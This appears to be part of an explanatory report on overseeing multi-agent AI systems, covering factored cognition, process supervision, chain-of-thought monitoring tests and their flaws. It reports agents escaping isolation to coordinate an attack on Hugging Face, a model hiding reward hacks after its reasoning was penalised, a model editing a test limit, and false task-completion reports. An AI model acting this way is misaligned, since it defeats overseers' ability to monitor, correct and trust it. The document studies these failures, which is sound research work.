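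### What the remedies achieve

Clearer instructions help somewhat. Cemri and colleagues tested fixes on ChatDev, a system in which agents play the staff of a software company. Better prompts raised its success rate from 25.0% to 34.4%, and a redesigned workflow raised it to 40.6%. These figures are consistent with 8, 11 and 13 successes out of 32, so the gains may come from only a few tasks. Similar fixes had mixed results on a second system, AG2. Stojanovska and colleagues told sub-agents to report failed searches to the orchestrator, with only limited gains.

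Changing the procedure can achieve more than asking agents to behave differently. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 agents to share all information, accuracy rose from 23.3% to 46.7% on three of their hidden-profile tasks. The table shows three changes to the procedure, which they tested on 18 tasks.

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
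| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Every agent's first message contains all its facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |
| Each agent shares one or two facts and an objection, then they vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |

Sharing everything works well when each agent has a few facts, but not when each has read 50,000 tokens. The last procedure is more practical because it needs only two short rounds of exchange before the vote. It also requires each agent to say why the leading option might be wrong. Adding a permanent dissenter is less reliable. On the three tasks, one dissenter raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

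Job titles in a prompt seem to do very little. In the game experiment, Anthropic tried a prompt that only told agents to form teams, one that listed the teams to form, and one that made a single agent the chief executive. It reports that the prompts "did not make much difference". Every game was bad, which may have hidden a benefit, but Pitre and colleagues also detected no effect from explicit roles. They found that a hierarchy stopped groups from switching back and forth between answers but didn't reduce failures overall.

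These findings are consistent with Cursor's experiment, in which a redesigned swarm had far fewer conflicting edits. Cursor changed how the agents divided and combined their work, whereas calling an agent "chief executive" doesn't give it any new information or stop two other agents from editing the same file.

An arbiter may help, since Kim and colleagues estimated that errors did less damage in teams whose orchestrator reviewed the work. Anthropic used an arbiter in its search for security flaws but didn't run the search without one, so we don't know how much the arbiter contributed. An arbiter built on the same model as the team may also make the same mistakes, and incorrect checks make up 9.1% of the failures in the 2025 list.

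An arbiter is likely to judge more reliably if it can consult evidence from outside the discussion. Pitre and colleagues found that letting agents look up sources cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that need facts from several documents. Increasing the team from three agents to seven had no significant effect. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) proposes using ordinary code to track progress, decide when to stop and run the final checks. It argues that this would eliminate the system-design and verification failures, which make up over two-thirds of the 2025 list. That claim is optimistic, because code can only check what someone can state as an exact rule.

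Shared records help only if agents read them and act on them. All the game teams had a forum and a common code store, but the older models still produced hundreds of changes that never became part of the game. A channel between agents can also help them do something nobody authorised. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

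When two users' instructions conflict, a person has to decide between them, because the agents have no authority to choose, however well they communicate. In Anthropic's experiment, the agents that asked for help did so only after a fight, and Anthropic doesn't report how often an agent asked before causing any damage. A scaffold could expose the conflict earlier by letting only one agent at a time claim the right to change a program. The second agent's request would then fail visibly, and the scaffold could notify both users before any work was lost.

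## Does splitting work into readable steps make it easier to oversee?

People cannot settle a conflict between agents or stop a bad plan until they know about it. Years before scaffolded agents came into use, some AI safety researchers hoped that small written steps would make such problems easier to find, because a person could judge each step even if nobody could check the whole task at once.

### A person who consults copies of themselves

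In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an idealised way of splitting up work called HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". A person has a limited time, say an hour, to answer a question. They can put smaller questions to a machine, which answers each one exactly as the same person would if they had an hour and the same kind of machine.

In effect, a tree of copies of one person works on the question. If each copy asks five questions and there are five levels below the top, the tree contains 3,906 copies. Each copy reads only its own question and the replies to the questions it asked. No machine can imitate a person exactly, so HCH is a thought experiment. Christiano used it to describe what people might conclude if they could think for far longer than a lifetime, in steps they could follow.

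*Amplification* is a way to approximate HCH by training. A person H answers questions by splitting them up and giving the pieces to copies of a weak model, A₀. Training then teaches a new model, A₁, to give those answers directly. The person repeats the process with copies of A₁, and so on:

$$A_{n+1}=\text{Distill}(\text{Amplify}(H,A_n))$$

Each round adds roughly one level to the tree. In 2018, Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tried this on five algorithmic problems, with a simple program in place of the person. One problem was to apply the same rearrangement many times, which can be split into applying it half as many times, twice. The models learned nearly as well as models trained on the correct answers, although they were given only the way to split each problem. But a distilled model answers in one call, without the tree, so people can inspect the work that produced its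 training answers but not the computation that replaces that work.

The research organisation Ought studied whether thinking can be divided this way in practice, and called the subject *factored cognition*. It started with human participants because the models of the time were too weak. In one experiment, programmers each worked on a problem for ten minutes, then passed their work to someone who had never seen it.

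### One question in a tree

The failed plan for the Leeds meeting makes a small example. It combined the Station Loft with lunch from Aire Catering.

| Question | Answer | What an overseer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Can the meeting go ahead on this plan? | No, because of answer 3 | Whether the answers below support this, and whether a question is missing |
| 1. Is the room free on 12 March, with space for 40? | Yes | The venue's reply and its stated capacity |
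| 2. Does the plan cost at most £2,000? | Yes, £1,830 | The sum of 2a and 2b |
| 2a. What does the room cost? | £1,150 | The quote |
| 2b. What does lunch cost? | £680 | The menu price, and 40 × £17 |
| 3. Does the venue admit outside caterers? | No | The rule on the venue's web page |

An overseer can check most rows in a minute without reading the others, and several people can share the job. If one answer is wrong, the tree also shows which conclusions depend on it.

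The top row is the hardest to check. Suppose the orchestrator had left out question 3. Every remaining answer would be correct, the top answer would be "yes", and the plan would still fail. To catch this, the overseer would have to think of the missing question. The tree helps a little, because a gap is easier to notice in a list of questions than in a long record of searches, but someone who has never organised a meeting might miss it in either.

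A tree of sub-questions also helps only if the final answer depends on it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' experiment was somewhat encouraging. Answering the sub-questions in separate contexts made the model rely more on its written sub-answers, but also made it somewhat less accurate.

### Judging steps instead of results

In 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought argued that developers should supervise a system's process rather than its outcomes. In a process-based system, people understand how the task is divided and judge the individual steps, whereas an outcome-based system is trained to produce good results, however it reaches them. For example, astronomers had reason to trust the James Webb Space Telescope before launch because engineers understood its design, not because they had launched many telescopes and kept the design that worked.

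Stuhlmüller and Byun's near-term reason was that many important questions, such as long-range forecasts and policy choices, have outcomes that arrive too late to train on. Their long-term reason was that a powerful system trained on a measured outcome may learn to exploit the difference between the measure and what people want, as a sub-agent does when it edits a test to make it pass. They also thought that whichever approach took hold first would be hard to replace.

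Early evidence was encouraging. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one model to judge maths solutions by their final answers and another to judge every step, using human labels. When choosing among many solutions to competition problems, the step-by-step model picked a correct one 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the other model.

Reasoning models write steps that people can read, but developers came to train them mostly by rewarding results. DeepSeek tried rewarding individual steps while developing R1, but found it hard to define a step and to tell whether an intermediate one was correct. The model could also exploit a learned judge of its steps.

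### Roles, with a person making the choice

In 2023, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a less demanding arrangement, which he called a *role architecture*. Some AI systems propose plans, others evaluate them, and others carry them out and update them as results arrive. People choose between the plans using the evaluations and explanations.

Each role is a short task with set inputs and a limited range of actions, so a model has to behave well only in its role, unlike a public chatbot, which has to behave well whatever anyone types. Drexler also wanted to limit the stakes of any single output and have plans proceed in stages so that people can revise them. He argued that extra roles cost little, because a new one may need only a new prompt and a cross-check uses computing time instead of a paid employee's time.

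Readers objected that models might start using words in ways people don't understand, especially after more training. Drexler agreed that relying on readable messages between models would be unwise. He thought it mattered more that people could understand the proposals, because a plan has to specify concrete actions and evaluators can reject one whose explanation is flawed. Checking proposals this way greatly reduces how much a person must read, but it makes the person depend on the evaluators. If the evaluators run on the same model as the planner, they may share its mistakes.

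For a role of this kind, the scaffold has to restrict what the agent can read and do, since a job title in the prompt is not enough.

### Where division can fail

Some thinking may not divide into steps. An experienced doctor may sense that a patient is seriously ill before being able to say why, and a thousand people with ten minutes each might never reproduce that judgement. Defenders of factored cognition can reply that a tree of subtasks could reach the same conclusion by a much longer route without copying the doctor's thinking, or could take the doctor's hunch as given and look for symptoms that would confirm it. But if a model supplies the hunch, that part of the tree is as hard to inspect as a model working alone.

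Small errors can also compound into a large one even when every step looks acceptable. Suppose an estimate multiplies the number of sites, the staff per site, the days of work and the daily wage, and each figure is 10% too high. An overseer who accepts errors of up to 10% will pass all four, but the total will be 46% too high. Comparing the total with the cost of a similar project would probably reveal the problem, so even a well-divided task needs a check on its outcome as well as its steps.

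Finally, parts that each look harmless can serve a harmful plan. Sometimes a piece of work is harmful because of how it will be used, which neither the sub-agent nor a reviewer of that piece can see. Reviewing more pieces doesn't help if none of them reveals the purpose. Overseers can also review the overall plan and record which request each piece serves. This works if the same overseer can see the whole tree of tasks and the stated purpose at the top is true.

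### Capability from the scaffold or from the model

In 2023, Christiano argued that a given level of capability is safer when it comes from a scaffold than from a larger model. With a scaffold, more of the work passes through steps and tools that people understand, so they can read more of it.

A critic in the same discussion doubted that scaffolds would matter much. He knew of no natural task where handing sub-problems to separate processes did better than a good prompt. He also expected training on whole tasks to replace hand-built scaffolds and make written reasoning less faithful. When he used OpenAI's Codex, it seemed to write programs in one go, which felt alien to him as a programmer.

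Christiano accepted that written reasoning on questions of any fixed difficulty would become less faithful as models learned to answer them directly. But he expected the advantage of written reasoning and tools to keep growing on harder questions, and he expected reinforcement learning to leave the steps at least superficially understandable. He saw a 50% chance that dividing a task between separate contexts would bring gains clearly as large as those from chain of thought.

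Reinforcement learning has replaced much of the hand-built scaffold, but reasoning models still write mostly readable text and benefit greatly from doing so. Dividing tasks between contexts has had mixed results, from large gains in financial analysis to large losses in Minecraft. Developers usually put scaffolds around their strongest models, so a better scaffold tends to add to a large model's abilities rather than replace the model.

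Models may now be doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique in OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model improved its performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) identifies the technique as *recurrent depth*, which lets a model do more computation before it has to write anything, in effect by running some of its layers again.

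Under the earlier limit of L × T sequential steps, a model with 120 layers must write at least 100 tokens to do a calculation with 12,000 sequential steps. If the model can run through all its layers twice per token, 50 tokens could be enough.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that Astra's depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, Astra must still write down much of any long calculation. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, so we can't tell from this how much deeper Astra is than the model it replaced. Some researchers also objected to the precedent, because they think no company should trade readable reasoning for performance. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, said the news, if true, might be the worst single development for AI safety so far.

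### What a monitor learns from the chain of thought

Companies use a *monitor*, usually another language model, to read an agent's record and flag anything suspicious, rather than relying on people to read every chain of thought. OpenAI already does this during training and when its own staff use agents, according to *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

They define *monitorability* as how well a monitor can predict a particular property of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. This differs from faithfulness. An agent doing long multiplication may use 2 × 2 = 4 without writing it down. Its chain is then incomplete, but a monitor that can supply the missing fact can still follow it. A chain could also be entirely faithful but written in French, and a monitor that can't read French could get no information from it.

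OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations, which together cover 24 environments. They are of three kinds:

- *Intervention tests* change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
- *Process tests* use maths and physics problems with only a few known routes to the answer. When the model answers correctly, the monitor has to find one of those routes in its reasoning.
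- *Outcome-property tests* use tasks whose results reveal misbehaviour, such as passing a software test that no honest program should be able to pass.

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, score the monitor by multiplying the share of positive cases it flags by the share of negative cases it clears:

$$\text{score}=\text{TPR}\times\text{TNR}$$

A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 95% of honest runs scores 0.855. One that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero. Accuracy would be misleading, because a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate if only 1% of runs involve cheating.

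A monitor with a good score can still raise many false alarms. If one run in 1,000 involves cheating, the monitor that scores 0.855 will flag about 50 runs without cheating for each run with it. The researchers say, based on experience rather than measurement, that false alarms from similar monitors haven't been a major problem in OpenAI's internal coding work.

Monitors given only the chain of thought did much better than those given only the agent's actions and final answers. Monitors given everything generally did best. Monitorability was usually low when monitors had only actions or short chains of thought to read. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Monitorability didn't decline much overall during two large reinforcement learning runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max.

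OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasoned for longer could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. The smaller model used more computation and was slightly less capable, a trade-off OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". This supports Christiano's argument that getting an ability through written work is safer than getting it from a larger model, though the comparison concerned chains of thought rather than divided tasks. OpenAI trained each model only once and measured ability only in maths, science and coding.

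Monitors did badly on some tests. They rarely detected when a model had changed its judgement of a personal dispute to please the user. They also did badly on a test in which the agent's tools failed and the agent falsely reported that it had done the job. Such a lie takes no planning, so the chain of thought may contain no sign of it. The results may also make OpenAI's models look better than they should, because every monitor was an OpenAI model too.

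Follow-up questions about the agent's behaviour helped, such as whether it had used the hint. The reasoning it wrote before replying was more informative than the reply.

### Problems with the tests

Intervention tests can't establish what caused each individual answer. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model picks the hinted option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% with it. The hint must therefore account for at least

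$$\frac{0.85-0.25}{0.85}\approx71\%$$

of the answers that match it. A monitor gets full marks for detecting cases if it flags that share of them. But in the example the hint actually determined 94% of those answers, because the model would have guessed the hinted option only when it wasn't following the hint. A monitor could miss a quarter of the influenced answers and still get full marks.

In a critique published in August 2026, researchers who worked with the released tests tried the hint test on three DeepSeek models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The hint rarely had a clear enough effect to score. On average, 16–24% of problems qualified in two of the sets. Only 3–5% qualified in the third, below the 10% that OpenAI requires before it reports a result. Different problems also qualified for each model, so two models' scores on the same set may come from different questions.

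They found a more basic fault in the supposedly impossible coding tasks, which is that at least one of them can be solved. OpenAI set the limits by taking a known solution and requiring one several times shorter or faster. For one task, the known solution had 1,317 characters and the limit was set at 96, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a correct program in 93. Under the test's scoring, that program would count as cheating, and a monitor that correctly judged it honest would be marked down.

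At the other extreme, one limit was so low, at 20 characters, that the model treated it as a typo. It raised the limit to 2,000 in the test file and wrote a normal solution. The critics leaned towards calling this cheating, but the test needs clearer cases. When they counted only hacks without a good excuse, scores on the length tasks rose by about 17 percentage points. In the strictest version of the speed tasks, 14 of 125 runs passed, all with honest solutions.

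These figures come from one model, which also served as the monitor, so other models could give quite different rates. The critics called the tests a valuable contribution but objected more broadly that only outcome-property tests measure whether a monitor detects harmful actions. Even if a professor's hint reliably appears in a model's reasoning, a plan to damage something might not.

### Google's accidental penalty

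The value of a readable chain also depends on how developers train the model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally exposed the model's written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

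Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% refers to how often words about hacking appeared. Over the same period, signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it had improved a lot, when its behaviour had got worse.

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would rise from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would fall only from 89 to 80. On these assumptions, the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, but it used far fewer of the words that a simple search would look for.

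This was a small run and not part of any released model, but when Google hid the reasoning from the grader in a comparable run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Guan and colleagues found a weaker effect when they deliberately penalised a model for mentioning three topics, including reward hacking. Monitorability fell slightly in only one of their 13 evaluations, perhaps because those topics seldom came up in training.

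This result complicates process supervision. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted developers to judge a system's steps, but training on those judgements can change what the model writes without changing what it does. Google says it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and OpenAI says it tries not to put strong pressure on it. The risk may be smaller in a tree where each call receives only the written results of the calls below it, because leaving something important out of a step also makes the next call worse. But every call still involves computation that nobody can read, and a penalty could shift more of the work into that computation.

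### More text than anyone can read

Delegating work to sub-agents multiplies the text that overseers have to read. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through their unauthorised message board, according to METR. A person who spent one minute on each and worked 40 hours a week would need about 29 weeks to read them all. Three investigators spent six days on site and used about $400,000 worth of model calls.

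Some of the findings were visible only across many contexts. The agents worked together on projects and reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked their own tasks in experiments to gather information for the others. Someone who read one such agent's record without the shared messages might have seen only an agent failing its task in a strange way.

Random checks are a poor way to find a plan that becomes clear only when someone compares two particular contexts. A reviewer who reads a random 1% of contexts has a 1% chance of seeing each of the two, but only about a 0.01% chance of seeing both.

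In the July incident, single contexts did contain warning signs. METR quotes the reasoning that agents wrote as they came across the message board and joined the attack. Hashim reports that many people think better monitoring of this reasoning could have let OpenAI step in much sooner. Chris Potts, a professor at Stanford, disagrees, arguing that the monitors would have raised many false alarms and added little to what ordinary monitoring of the computer systems could show.

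Monitors also have limited context, so a large team of agents needs a team of monitors. Each monitor reads part of the record and reports to another, so information can be lost between monitors just as it can between the agents they oversee. A monitor may leave out a detail that seems unimportant by itself, and the monitor that combines the reports can't follow up on a detail that is missing from them.
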